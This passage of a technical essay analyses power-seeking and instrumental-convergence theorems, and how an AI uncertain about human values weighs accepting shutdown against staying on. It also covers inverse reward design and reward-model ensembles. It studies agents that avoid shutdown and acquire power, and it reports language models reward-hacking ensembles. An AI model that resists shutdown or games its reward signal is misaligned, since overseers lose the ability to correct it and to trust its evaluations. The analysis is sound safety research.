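Gallow's assumptions allow the differences in spread, at least up to the limiting case where shutdown's value is certain. Making the jobs equally valuable violates his independence assumption, and raising shutdown's mean violates his assumption of equal means. A machine that had learned something about shutdown would typically violate the equal-means assumption too. In this example, raising shutdown's mean by one standard deviation is enough to reverse the majority.

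Under his own assumptions, Gallow finds three biases, none of which is simply a bias towards power. If he also assumes that all the distributions are normal with the same spread, Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. Every act has the same expected utility on average, but a gamble's expected utility is an average over several worlds, so it stays closer to the mean. The spread for an act is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_W p_W^2}$, where $p_W$ is the probability that the act leads to world $W$. This factor is 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/2 for an even gamble over four worlds. Given one certain act and two such gambles, Sia chooses the certain act about 40% of the time and each gamble about 30%.

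Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. If Sia improves her own cognition, she may leave more to chance, because she won't know in advance what she will choose once she is smarter. Gallow also warns that a bias towards a choice doesn't make that choice likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either.

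He also finds that Sia will often preserve her desires. In his example, she will later choose between prizes $a$ and $b$, and can first adopt new desires that would make her choose $a$. If she keeps her current desires, she gets whichever prize she prefers. If she changes them, she gets $a$ in a world where her desires have changed. Gallow shows that she is more than 50% likely to keep her current desires. If the values of the three relevant worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability is two-thirds, because keeping her desires leaves two of the three worlds open to her. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-authored by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the more general claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

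The remaining bias favours acts that allow more choices later, and is the closest to Turner and colleagues' result. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow, and so on for ten days. If her desires for the ten prizes are independent draws from one distribution, today's prize has a 10% chance of being the best. If she correctly predicts her later choices, she will therefore wait 90% of the time. If she instead picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she will also tend to wait, since only one of the ten plans takes today's prize.

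Plans that give an agent more choices can also put its survival at risk, though. In Gallow's example, Sia chooses between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which carries a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If she can play up to nine rounds, she has ten plans, one for each number of rounds from zero to nine. If she is equally likely to pick each plan, she has a 90% chance of playing at least once and only about a 50% chance of surviving the game. Gallow concludes that his three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of superintelligence.

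### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney assumes less than Gallow about the shape of the distribution but more about its symmetry. He requires the distribution to be symmetric, rules out no utility function in advance, and gives zero probability to an agent that likes every outcome equally. He does not assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

Tarsney describes each position an agent could be in by the lotteries available from it, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. He considers four ways in which one position could give more power than another, and works out how a random agent would choose between them:

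| Lotteries in the more powerful position | Random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| All those in the other position, and more | More likely to choose it |
| All those in the other position, with room to adjust each in every direction | Almost certain to choose it |
| A relabelled copy of those in the other position, and more | At least as likely to choose it |
| A relabelled copy, with room to adjust each in every direction | More likely to choose it |

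"Room to adjust" means that the agent could take any lottery available from the weaker position, move a little probability from any outcome to any other, and the resulting lottery would be available from the stronger position. Unless the agent values all outcomes equally, some such move improves the lottery.

The case closest to Turner and colleagues' condition is the one where the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller set plus extra lotteries. Here Tarsney can rule out only that the smaller set is favoured. Suppose going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to three outcomes, while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first of down's lotteries is up's lottery with the first two outcomes swapped, and the second is extra. But the agent prefers up if it likes the first outcome better than the second, and down if it likes the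 second better, so it is equally likely to prefer either. The extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

Symmetry also doesn't help compare two positions when neither contains a copy of the other. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict the choices of all his random agents. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three up. With four outcomes, he compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

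An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the other three a utility of 1. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome, but only 5/6 if it makes a good one more likely. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other three a utility of 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 if it rules out a bad outcome and 1/2 if it makes the good one more likely. Symmetric distributions can put nearly all their probability on either kind of agent, so two equally symmetric distributions can lead to opposite choices. The condition derived from the swap argument has the same limit, because a symmetric posterior settles the comparison only if one branch contains a copy of the other.

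Some of Tarsney's results compare two positions where one contains all of the other's lotteries without relabelling. These results apply to an uncertain machine without any symmetry assumption. More options can't reduce the best expected utility available, whatever the utility function. With room to adjust, the more powerful position is strictly better under every hypothesis that distinguishes between outcomes. It is also strictly better under the average of the hypotheses, unless that average gives every outcome the same utility. A machine could therefore have evidence that strongly favours some values over others and still prefer the more powerful position.

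Tarsney acknowledges that real choices will rarely if ever have exactly this structure, because most actions rule something out. Survival comes close in his framework, since an agent that stays alive could do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed. But this treats a machine that is on and idle as equivalent to one that is off, and a person who wants to turn it off may disagree. If the machine's hypotheses about its values include that person's view, being off is an outcome it can't get by staying on.

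The same problem arises if the machine might care how it gains power. Tarsney notes that an agent could be averse to seeking power, so no goal would be certain to attract every agent. He suggests that agents might still lean towards power on balance, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's basic preferences should think an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it. But a machine that has watched how people react when someone takes power over them has some evidence about those preferences.

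## What evidence about human values does to the symmetry

Whether evidence breaks the symmetry between a value hypothesis $R$ and $\phi\cdot R$, the same hypothesis after a swap of rewards, depends on how probable the evidence is under each. Dividing Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other gives

$$\frac{P(\phi\cdot R \mid e)}{P(R \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid \phi\cdot R)}{P(e \mid R)} \times \frac{P(\phi\cdot R)}{P(R)}$$

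If the evidence is equally likely under both hypotheses, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The posterior is therefore exactly as symmetric as the prior under any swap that doesn't change the likelihood of the evidence.

Suppose the corridor machine starts with a 25% probability that people most want it in each of its four places, and then someone turns it off for the night. It had put the probability of being turned off at 80% if people most want it off and 20% if they most want it in any one of the jobs. Its posterior is now 57% for shutdown and 14% for each job. Swapping two jobs still leaves the posterior unchanged, because the evidence didn't distinguish between them. Swapping shutdown with a job changes the posterior, and the symmetry condition needs a swap of that kind. The probability that entering is best is now only 43%.

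### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar apply Turner and Tadepalli's theorem to an agent whose training has ruled out many goals. They assume that the agent learns a goal during training, and they treat this goal as a reward function that may differ from the one its designers used. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions are optimal in all the states it visited during training.

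Their example is CoinRun, a game in which designers reward an agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the set includes reward functions for reaching the coin and for reaching the end. When other researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is about an agent that enters a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. Neither the new state nor the shutdown state came up in training. The theorem considers the set of reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state leaves that behaviour optimal, they argue, so the swapped reward function is also in the set. The set therefore meets the retargetability theorem's condition on admissible inputs.

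They count the reward for shutdown once, when the agent enters that state. A recurrent state is one that the agent can return to again and again with certainty. Let $V$ be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to it, which grows without limit as the discount rate $\gamma$ approaches 1. If shutting down is optimal, its single reward must be at least as large as $V$ rewards from the recurrent state:

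$$r_{\text{shutdown}} \;\geq\; V\, r_{\text{recurrent}}$$

If $V$ is above 1, shutdown must have the larger of the two rewards. After the swap, the agent can collect that reward $V$ times by staying on, so it does. There is a separate swap for each recurrent state with $V$ above 1. If there are $n$ such states, at least $n$ times as many compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutting down, a share of at least $n/(n+1)$. That is 75% for three states and 99% for ninety-nine.

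Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely they are to hold:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks the goal at random, with equal chances, from the training-compatible set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.

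The assumption about negative rewards can reverse the result. Suppose the agent can go straight to any of three jobs and do it forever, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so that $V$ is 10. If the rewards for the three jobs and for shutdown are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutting down is best only once in 4,000 draws. If they are uniform between −1 and 0, every further step adds a negative reward, and shutting down is best 86% of the time. In the corridor, where the agent also collects the reward for shutdown at every step, shutting down is best 25% of the time in both cases. The result therefore depends a good deal on how the modeller scores being off.

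The step in which swapped reward functions stay in the set also needs a condition that isn't on the list. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) find that a learner watching optimal behaviour can infer almost nothing about rewards in unvisited states, except that those rewards don't make it worthwhile to leave the states the demonstrator stayed in.

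For example, suppose an agent spends its training at a desk for a reward of 1 per step, though it could have walked to a new site at any time. At the site it can either shut down for a single reward of 5 or do a job for 0.2 per step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, staying at the desk is worth 10 and leaving is worth at most 4.5, so this goal is consistent with the agent's behavior in training. If we swap the two rewards at the site, the job gives 5 per step and leaving is worth 45. An agent with that goal would have left, so the training rules it out. The proof works if the agent couldn't reach the new site during training, as when every level of a game is separate. Otherwise, training also gives evidence about the rewards at places the agent could have gone to but didn't.

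### Ruling hypotheses in or out

The training-compatible set works like a value posterior in which evidence can only keep a hypothesis or eliminate it. The likelihood $P(e \mid R)$ is 1 if the observed behaviour $e$ is optimal under $R$ and 0 otherwise. If the prior gives all reward functions equal weight, which is only possible if rewards have an upper limit, Bayes' rule gives equal weight to those that remain. A machine that learned from watching people and assumed they never made mistakes would calculate its posterior the same way.

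A more realistic learner allows for mistakes, so evidence makes some hypotheses less likely without eliminating them. This makes no difference for states that the evidence doesn't cover, where both learners are left with their prior. Krakovna and Kramar's second assumption amounts to choosing a prior under which the agent's reward for one new state gives no information about its reward for another.

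The set itself expresses the engineer's kind of uncertainty, since Krakovna and Kramar's agent has only one goal.

### Objections to the random draw

When Krakovna posted the result online, Turner objected that trained networks don't learn goals this way, at least in the systems he cares about, such as large language models. Krakovna replied that she had assumed standard reinforcement learning and hadn't meant the result to apply to language models, though some version might hold for fine-tuned ones. Turner asked which assumption excluded them. He later accepted one answer, that fine-tuning usually penalizes moving too far from the original model, while the theorem includes no such penalty.

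He also repeated his complaint about treating reward functions as goals. Another commenter replied that the result only requires the agent to act as if it were maximising a reward function, not to have one stored inside the network. Krakovna agreed and offered to reword the passage that suggested otherwise.

Turner's best objection used an experiment in which researchers trained a network to steer a mouse through mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes, the mouse tended to head for the top right and to look for cheese once it was there. The training-compatible set doesn't constrain rewards in new mazes, so it includes, for example, a reward for reaching the bottom-left square. Most of its members would send the mouse neither to the cheese nor to the top right. The observed behaviour was therefore very unlikely under a random draw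 from the set, but Turner had predicted something close to it by assuming that the network would pursue things that had accompanied reward in training.

Krakovna accepted that the set can't generally predict what an agent will do in a new situation. She claimed only that one can predict a tendency to seek power. She expected Turner's kind of goal to produce this tendency too, since power goes along with many rewards. Turner conceded that power-seeking would follow from her assumptions, but thought the maze result made those assumptions less likely. He still expected agents to converge on instrumental goals, but didn't think the theorem gave a valid argument for this.

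Turner is right about the theorem. Its forecast about shutdown relies on the same random-draw assumption that fails in the mazes. Krakovna's other reason for expecting power-seeking may be sound, but it is an informal argument about which goals training favours, and the proof adds no support to it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls the result "analytic, not experimental" and leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost. Tarsney makes the more general point that theorems give only limited support to instrumental convergence if they need substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals.

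### Twenty unknown values or one

A simple example shows how much the prior can matter. Suppose a machine has learned that shutdown is worth 0.7. If it stays on, it can choose among $N$ novel outcomes, about which it has no evidence. Its prior for the value of each one is uniform between 0 and 1.

If the values are independent, each outcome has a 70% chance of being worse than shutdown. The chance that at least one is better is

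$$1 - 0.7^N$$

which is 76% for four outcomes and 99.9% for twenty. If all the novel outcomes have the same unknown value, then either all of them are better than shutdown or none is. The chance that staying on is best is 30%, whether there is one outcome or a million. In between, each outcome's value might be the average of a part common to all of them and a part of its own, both uniform between 0 and 1:

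| Novel outcomes' values | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 20 | Limit for large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 76% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Half common, half independent | 18% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| All the same | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

All three priors are symmetric in the sense that swapping novel outcomes with one another leaves them unchanged. The machine's evidence is also the same in every row. The priors differ in whether learning the value of one novel outcome would give the machine any information about the others.

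Krakovna and Kramar's random draw belongs in the first row, except that they also treat the value of shutdown as unknown. If five values were drawn independently from the same range, and every reward were collected equally often, staying on would be best with probability 4/5. Once people have given the machine good evidence about shutdown, the central swap in their proof no longer produces a hypothesis that fits the evidence.

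Hypotheses about human values are usually closer to the last row, because people judge outcomes by features that many of them share, such as whether someone gets hurt or whether the people affected agreed. Suppose the machine can only reach the novel outcomes by ignoring a person who is trying to turn it off. If she minds being ignored, she minds it whichever job the machine then does, so all of those outcomes lose value together.

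Say the machine gives an 80% probability to a hypothesis under which ignoring her costs 0.3, and a 20% probability to one under which it costs nothing. If it costs 0.3, no novel outcome can be worth more than 0.7, however many there are. The chance that staying on is best is then

$$0.2 \times (1 - 0.7^N)$$

which is 15% for four independent outcomes and can never exceed 20%. The machine doesn't need any evidence about the individual jobs to reach this conclusion. Evidence about consent from quite different situations would do, provided that it expects consent to matter in the same way here.

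Shared features don't always favour shutdown. If the machine had reason to think that people value whatever it would do with more resources, all the novel outcomes would become more valuable together. When outcomes share features, adding more of them is no longer a reason to expect one to be better, so whether the machine favours shutdown depends on what it believes about a few features.

### The weight on lava

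A machine can also meet a feature it has never seen. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) works out what it should then believe. In the paper, a designer, Alice, writes down a reward function for a robot, which would normally maximise it wherever it went. The paper suggests that the robot should instead treat the function as evidence about what Alice wants, given the places she had in mind when she wrote it.

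In their model, a reward function is a list of weights on features, such as the number of steps a robot spends on grass. Alice has true weights $w$ and writes down proxy weights $\tilde w$, which the robot follows in training. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the behaviour that results. Alice makes mistakes, but she is more likely to write down a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true weights:

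$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)$$

The number $\beta$ represents how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over her true weights.

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid with targets, dirt, grass and lava. Apart from the targets, the training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. Alice wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and she doesn't think of lava. In the formula, the weight on lava multiplies the amount of lava the robot encounters in training, which is zero whichever proxy she writes. So the weight on lava doesn't affect how likely she was to write the proxy she did, and the robot's posterior for that weight is the same as its prior.

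The test maps are about 5% lava, and a robot that takes Alice's proxy literally drives through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample a set of weights from the posterior and have their robot choose the route that does best under the worst of those weights. This robot reliably avoids the lava in the simple version. In a harder version, the robot sees 50 measurements of each square instead of a label. It avoids the lava about as well if Alice's proxy is a weighted sum of the measurements, but less well if her proxy relies on a classifier that must label every square dirt, grass or target.

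The robot is cautious because it plans for the worst case. If it maximised its average reward instead, and the prior for the lava weight averaged zero, it would drive through the lava. But planning for the worst case would also make it avoid a novel pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that a robot will eventually need to use its posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because the worst weights for a route depend on what one compares it with. In the paper's two-action example, if the second action counts as zero, the robot takes the first only if every sampled hypothesis prefers it.

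At an off switch, a machine that plans in this way could shut down or carry on with the same posterior, depending on the reference point its designers choose. If they treat being off as zero, it shuts down unless staying on scores higher under every hypothesis it has sampled. If they treat carrying on as zero, it carries on unless shutdown scores higher under every one. In Lavaland, the robot's average behaviour in training worked best as the reference point, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

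None of this settles which prior the robot should have. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes that there is a prior and that the robot can approximately calculate a posterior from it. If the prior gives no weight to anything like Alice's true reward function, the method can't be expected to work. In an extreme case, the robot stores the colour of each square and can only value sums of red, green and blue, and no such sum is likely to capture what she wants.

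### What unlimited data would leave open

More data from lava-free maps would never determine the weight on lava. Researchers call a reward function partially identifiable if several candidates would fit even infinite data from a given source. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a source's ambiguity by grouping the reward functions that a learner could converge to from the same data.

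How much uncertainty about the reward function remains depends on the kind of evidence. A person who always acts optimally only shows the learner what she does in the states she visits. Someone who makes occasional mistakes, with worse mistakes less likely, is more informative. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited data from such a person reveal how she would act in every state she can reach. She eventually tries every action, and how rarely she takes one shows how bad she thinks it is. The data still can't distinguish between reward functions that lead to the same behaviour, and the rewards for states she can't reach remain unknown.

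Comparisons provide more information about human values. If people can compare any two short stretches of possible behaviour, including ones that start in states nobody has visited, then unlimited answers determine the rewards for everything that can happen. This result also requires people to make more mistakes when the two options are close in value. If they never made mistakes, the learner would find out which option they preferred but not by how much.

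These results assume that the learner has the right model of how people make mistakes and will use what it learns in the same environment. If it moves to an environment with very different states, Skalse and colleagues expect the reward function to "mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm". Inductive bias is an algorithm's tendency to favour some explanations over others that fit the data equally well, so it acts as a prior, though often nobody has written it down.

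A much smaller change can cause the same problem if rewards depend on how an action turns out. Suppose pressing a button leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. Rewards of 0 for red and 1 for blue average 0.5, and so do rewards of 10 for red and −9 for blue, so a person's choice whether to press the button can't distinguish these hypotheses. If someone then rewires the button so that it always leads to the red room, pressing it is worth 0 under one hypothesis and 10 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the effects of actions change, a learner with this kind of ambiguity could assign any value to those actions.

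### Do reward models agree on unfamiliar inputs?

In current practice, the closest things to posteriors over values are uncertain reward models. A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. They can estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing their scores. This ensemble is a rough substitute for a posterior, with each model serving as one hypothesis about values.

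Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied these ensembles in detail in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times on each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, the 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate. For example, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy at judging summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

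The reward models disagreed on less familiar data. When Eisenstein and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 16 answers, two models from different initial training runs picked different answers more than half the time, on both summaries and helpful dialogue. Training a language model to score well with one reward model increased the disagreement further. Reward models that shared their initial training agreed more, including when they overrated an answer.

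This is roughly what one would expect if evidence settles values only in the situations it covers. An ensemble of reward models can use this disagreement. With the largest models, summaries chosen by the average score of five separately pretrained reward models beat the original language model's summaries 90% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for five reward models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a typical single model.

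But the members also made the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five ways in which language models exploited every member of an ensemble at once. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length in one task, while in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are right.

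Later papers report a similar pattern. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that ensembles help most if their members already differ before they learn from human preferences, and that members trained on related data can share errors. This is a reason for caution about ensembles that take less compute, such as the one in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), made of ten fine-tuned versions of one small model, Gemma 2B. The penalty for disagreement among the ten produced a language model whose rewards varied less, but it couldn't have applied to mistakes that all ten made.

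Bayesian reward models calculate their uncertainty from a prior instead. One common design takes a language model's internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers $z$, and gives the answer a reward of $\theta^\top z$. The weights $\theta$ start with a prior variance of $1/\lambda$ in every direction. After training, the uncertainty about an answer's reward is approximately

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top$$

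where the sum is over the pairs of answers that people compared, $z^+$ represents the preferred answer in each pair, and $I$ is the identity matrix. In a direction in which no two compared answers differed, the sum contributes nothing and the variance is still $1/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1 and 99 pairs each differed by one unit in a single direction, the standard deviation in that direction falls from 1 to 0.1. In every direction at right angles to it, the standard deviation is still 1. The model does with human comparisons what the robot did with lava.

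The design also determines which values are correlated. If the language model represents twenty unfamiliar outcomes by nearly the same numbers, the reward model gives them nearly the same value, as in the last row of the table. If their representations point in twenty unrelated directions that no comparison covered, their values are independent. The choice between the two priors therefore depends on what the language model learned before anyone collected people's preferences.

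*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this design with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which gets a range of scores by randomly switching off parts of one network. It uses starting models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three sets of human or AI preferences, the largest with about 273,000 comparisons. The Bayesian design did best in most settings but not all. Results depended heavily on the starting model, and methods that build on fixed representations did much better if that model had already been trained to predict preferences. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

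Those results come from a standard benchmark of paired answers, and the study did not train language models with the rewards. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) looks at less familiar inputs. It infers a posterior over the reward function that a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, appears to follow, and adds irrelevant keywords to prompts. The posterior's variance rose with a prompt's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This is desirable, because the model should be unsure about strange inputs. However, in a design like the Bayesian one above, the formula for the variance is a measure of distance from the training comparisons, so a high correlation is little evidence about whether the posterior is centred on the right values.

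Developers also have to decide what a system should do when its reward model is unsure. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, recommends holding a language model closer to its original behaviour in that case, and says that Bayesian reward models usually cope better with unfamiliar inputs. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead proposes a reward model that infers a posterior from a few examples supplied at the time of use. A user who knew about a gap in the training data could then correct it directly.

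No known study measures what a learned posterior implies about acquiring power. The experiments above concern summaries, chat answers and factual accuracy, so they don't show how much of an ensemble would favour avoiding shutdown, or whether its members would agree for a good reason. Researchers could test this with an ensemble of existing reward models. Each member would score twenty-one outcomes, one in which a machine accepts shutdown and twenty in which it avoids shutdown and then does a different thing each time. If the scores for those twenty rose and fell together from one member to the next, adding more such outcomes would hardly change how many members preferred at least one of them to shutdown. If the scores varied independently, nearly every member would eventually rate one above shutdown as more were added.

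## How an uncertain agent values options

Suppose the corridor machine's posterior gives 25% probability to each of four hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, only one place (shutdown or one of the three jobs) earns 1 per step, and it is a different place for each hypothesis. With average reward, three of the four hypotheses favour entering. But if the machine will learn nothing more, it is indifferent between entering and shutting down, because it has to settle on one place and every place has a 25% chance of being right. If someone will tell it the right place once it is inside, entering is worth 0.75 and shutting down is still worth 0.25, so it enters.

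### Acting on the average

In Turner and colleagues' model, a policy's total is the sum of each state's reward times the visits the policy makes there, which they write as $\mathbf{f}^\top\mathbf{r}$. This total is linear in the rewards. A machine that has to fix its whole policy now can therefore average the rewards over its hypotheses first and plan afterwards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{f}^\top\mathbf{r}\right] = \mathbf{f}^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}] = \mathbf{f}^\top\bar{\mathbf{r}}$$

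An agent that is uncertain about its reward function does whatever an agent certain of the average reward function $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$ would do, even if $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$ resembles none of its hypotheses. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses. Job A earns 10 and job B earns 0 under the first, the reverse holds under the second, and shutdown earns 7 under both. One of the jobs is certain to be the best option, but the agent shuts down because shutdown's expected reward is 7 and each job's is only 5.

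The same reasoning explains the machine's indifference with the symmetric posterior. If no permutation changes a posterior, $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$ gives every state the same reward. All visit distributions add up to the same total at a given discount rate, so every policy is equally good. A machine that can't learn therefore has no reason to prefer the larger branch, even though the same symmetry makes most hypotheses favour it.

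### What learning adds

A machine that will learn the right reward function before it uses its options can follow a different policy under each hypothesis. What it expects from a state is the average of the best totals, which is never less than the best average total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\mathbf{f}}\ \mathbf{f}^\top\mathbf{r}\right] \;\geq\; \max_{\mathbf{f}}\ \mathbf{f}^\top\bar{\mathbf{r}}$$

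The inequality holds because the machine could always ignore what it learned and follow the policy it would have chosen anyway. The difference between the two sides is the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning before choosing.

POWER is the left-hand side expressed per step, excluding the current state's reward. So if the distribution is the machine's own posterior, POWER is the machine's expected reward per step, assuming it will learn the true reward function before its next choice without giving up any reward to do so.

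In the two-room example, with independent rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount rate of 0.5, the two kinds of machine value the states as follows:

| State | Will learn the rewards first | Will learn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lower state, left-hand room | 0.61 | 1/2 |
| Lower state, right-hand room | 2/3 | 1/2 |

In the right-hand room, the learner takes the better of two lasting options. The non-learner has to pick one blindly and expects 1/2, the same as from the dead end. The learner's advantage of 1/6 over the dead end therefore comes entirely from expected learning.

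Options are less valuable when the machine will learn less. If it will learn only one of the two rewards, it can take that one when it is above 1/2 and the other when it isn't. It then expects 5/8, which gives it three-quarters of the gain from learning both. If half of each reward is common to both states and only the other half is independent, the machine expects 7/12 from learning both, and the gain is half as large as usual. If the two rewards are always equal, learning them doesn't help the machine choose, and the second option is worth nothing.

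Even a machine that will learn its true values can also prefer shutdown to keeping its options open, if it is confident enough that shutdown is best. If the corridor machine assigns a 70% probability to shutdown being best and 10% to each job, entering and then learning the truth is worth 0.3, while shutting down is worth 0.7. A branch's value here equals the probability that it contains the best option, because each hypothesis rewards only one place, always with a reward of 1. In this special case, a learning machine would maximise the same probability that appears in Turner and colleagues' theorems.

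### Plans that wait for an answer

What a machine expects to learn affects its plan only if it takes that learning into account when planning. Rohin Shah's 2020 paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, compares two designs. The reward-learning design has one module that works out what people want and another that acts on the first module's answer. The assistance design combines the two, so the machine can plan to learn about the reward.

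In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who can't be reached until she comes home. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and any guess will probably be wrong. But all three pies need the same crust, so an assistive robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and finishes the pie. A system with separate modules can't form this plan, because its acting module doesn't account for what the system could learn later.

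Making the crust keeps three options open and uses up flour before the robot knows what Alice wants. It is a small, harmless example of acquiring something useful under most hypotheses, and it makes sense because the robot will later learn what she wants. A separated design would give no value to waiting for that information, though it might keep options open for other reasons, such as a high average reward for doing so.

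### When the majority loses

Hypotheses usually differ in how much they have at stake. Suppose that acquiring some power gains 1 under 90% of a machine's probability and loses 20 under the other 10%. The expected change is

$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 20 = -1.1$$

so the machine leaves the power alone, although it is 90% sure that taking it would be right. With these probabilities, the dissenting hypotheses prevail whenever their loss is more than nine times the majority's gain. The stakes can work the other way too. If 90% of the probability is on hypotheses under which power costs 1, and 10% is on hypotheses under which it gains 20, the expected change is +1.1 and the machine takes power that it thinks is probably bad.

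Turner and colleagues remark that the probability of being optimal measures "median" optimal value, while POWER depends on the mean. In the first example, the median change is a gain of 1 and the mean change is a loss of 1.1. The machine that maximises expected reward follows the mean, whereas one that chose by a probability-weighted vote of its hypotheses would follow the median.

These figures can already include the effects of later learning. A loss of 20 might be what remains after the machine has acquired the power, learned that this was wrong and done its best to make amends. If it could hand most of the power back, the loss might fall to 5, and the expected change would be 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4. The machine would then acquire the power before finding out whether doing so was wrong. Hypotheses on which acquiring power is wrong are therefore most effective at deterring the machine when the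 harm they predict is hard to undo.

### Whose units?

The comparison between 1 and 20 assumes that both hypotheses measure reward in the same units. A single reward function's units are arbitrary, because multiplying every reward by 20 doesn't change its optimal policies. An average over hypotheses needs a common scale, but the probability that an action is optimal doesn't, because rescaling leaves it unchanged.

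One remedy is to rescale every hypothesis so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. No loss can then exceed 1, however terrible the outcome, and 10% of the probability can subtract at most 0.1 from the expected value. The machine takes the power as soon as the majority's gain $g$ satisfies

$$0.9\,g > 0.1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad g > 0.11$$

The rescaled gain also depends on outcomes that are not at stake in the decision. Suppose the loss under the dissenting hypothesis spans that hypothesis's whole range, while the gain under the majority hypothesis is still 1 before rescaling. If the best and worst outcomes under the majority hypothesis are 5 apart, the rescaled gain is 0.2 and the machine takes the power. If adding a worse outcome, even one irrelevant to the decision, widens that range to 10, the rescaled gain falls to 0.1 and the machine refuses.

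Without rescaling, one extreme hypothesis can determine the agent's choices. Heitzig and Potham (2026) note in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that a natural range from 0 to 1 prevents domination by "utility monsters", whose unlimited utility outweighs everyone else's. Turner and colleagues likewise restrict POWER to distributions with bounded rewards, because otherwise the average might not exist. But a bound also limits how negative the reward for a catastrophe can be under any hypothesis, so a designer who sets one is deciding how much a small chance of disaster should count.

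Observing people may not determine the units of their rewards. The LessWrong post *reward learning summary* models a person as a reward function together with a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. Many such pairs produce the same behaviour, so a machine that already knows how the person behaves can't tell them apart by observing more. For example, a perfect planner behaves the same way if all its rewards are multiplied by 20.

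People presumably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but a machine can infer the stakes from a person's error rate only if it already knows how reliably she chooses. Suppose she chooses each of two options with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $\beta$ measures her reliability. With $\beta = 1$, she picks the better option 73% of the time if the options differ in $R$ by 1, and errs about once in 500 million choices if they differ by 20. With $\beta = 0.05$, she picks the better option 73% of the time when they differ by 20.

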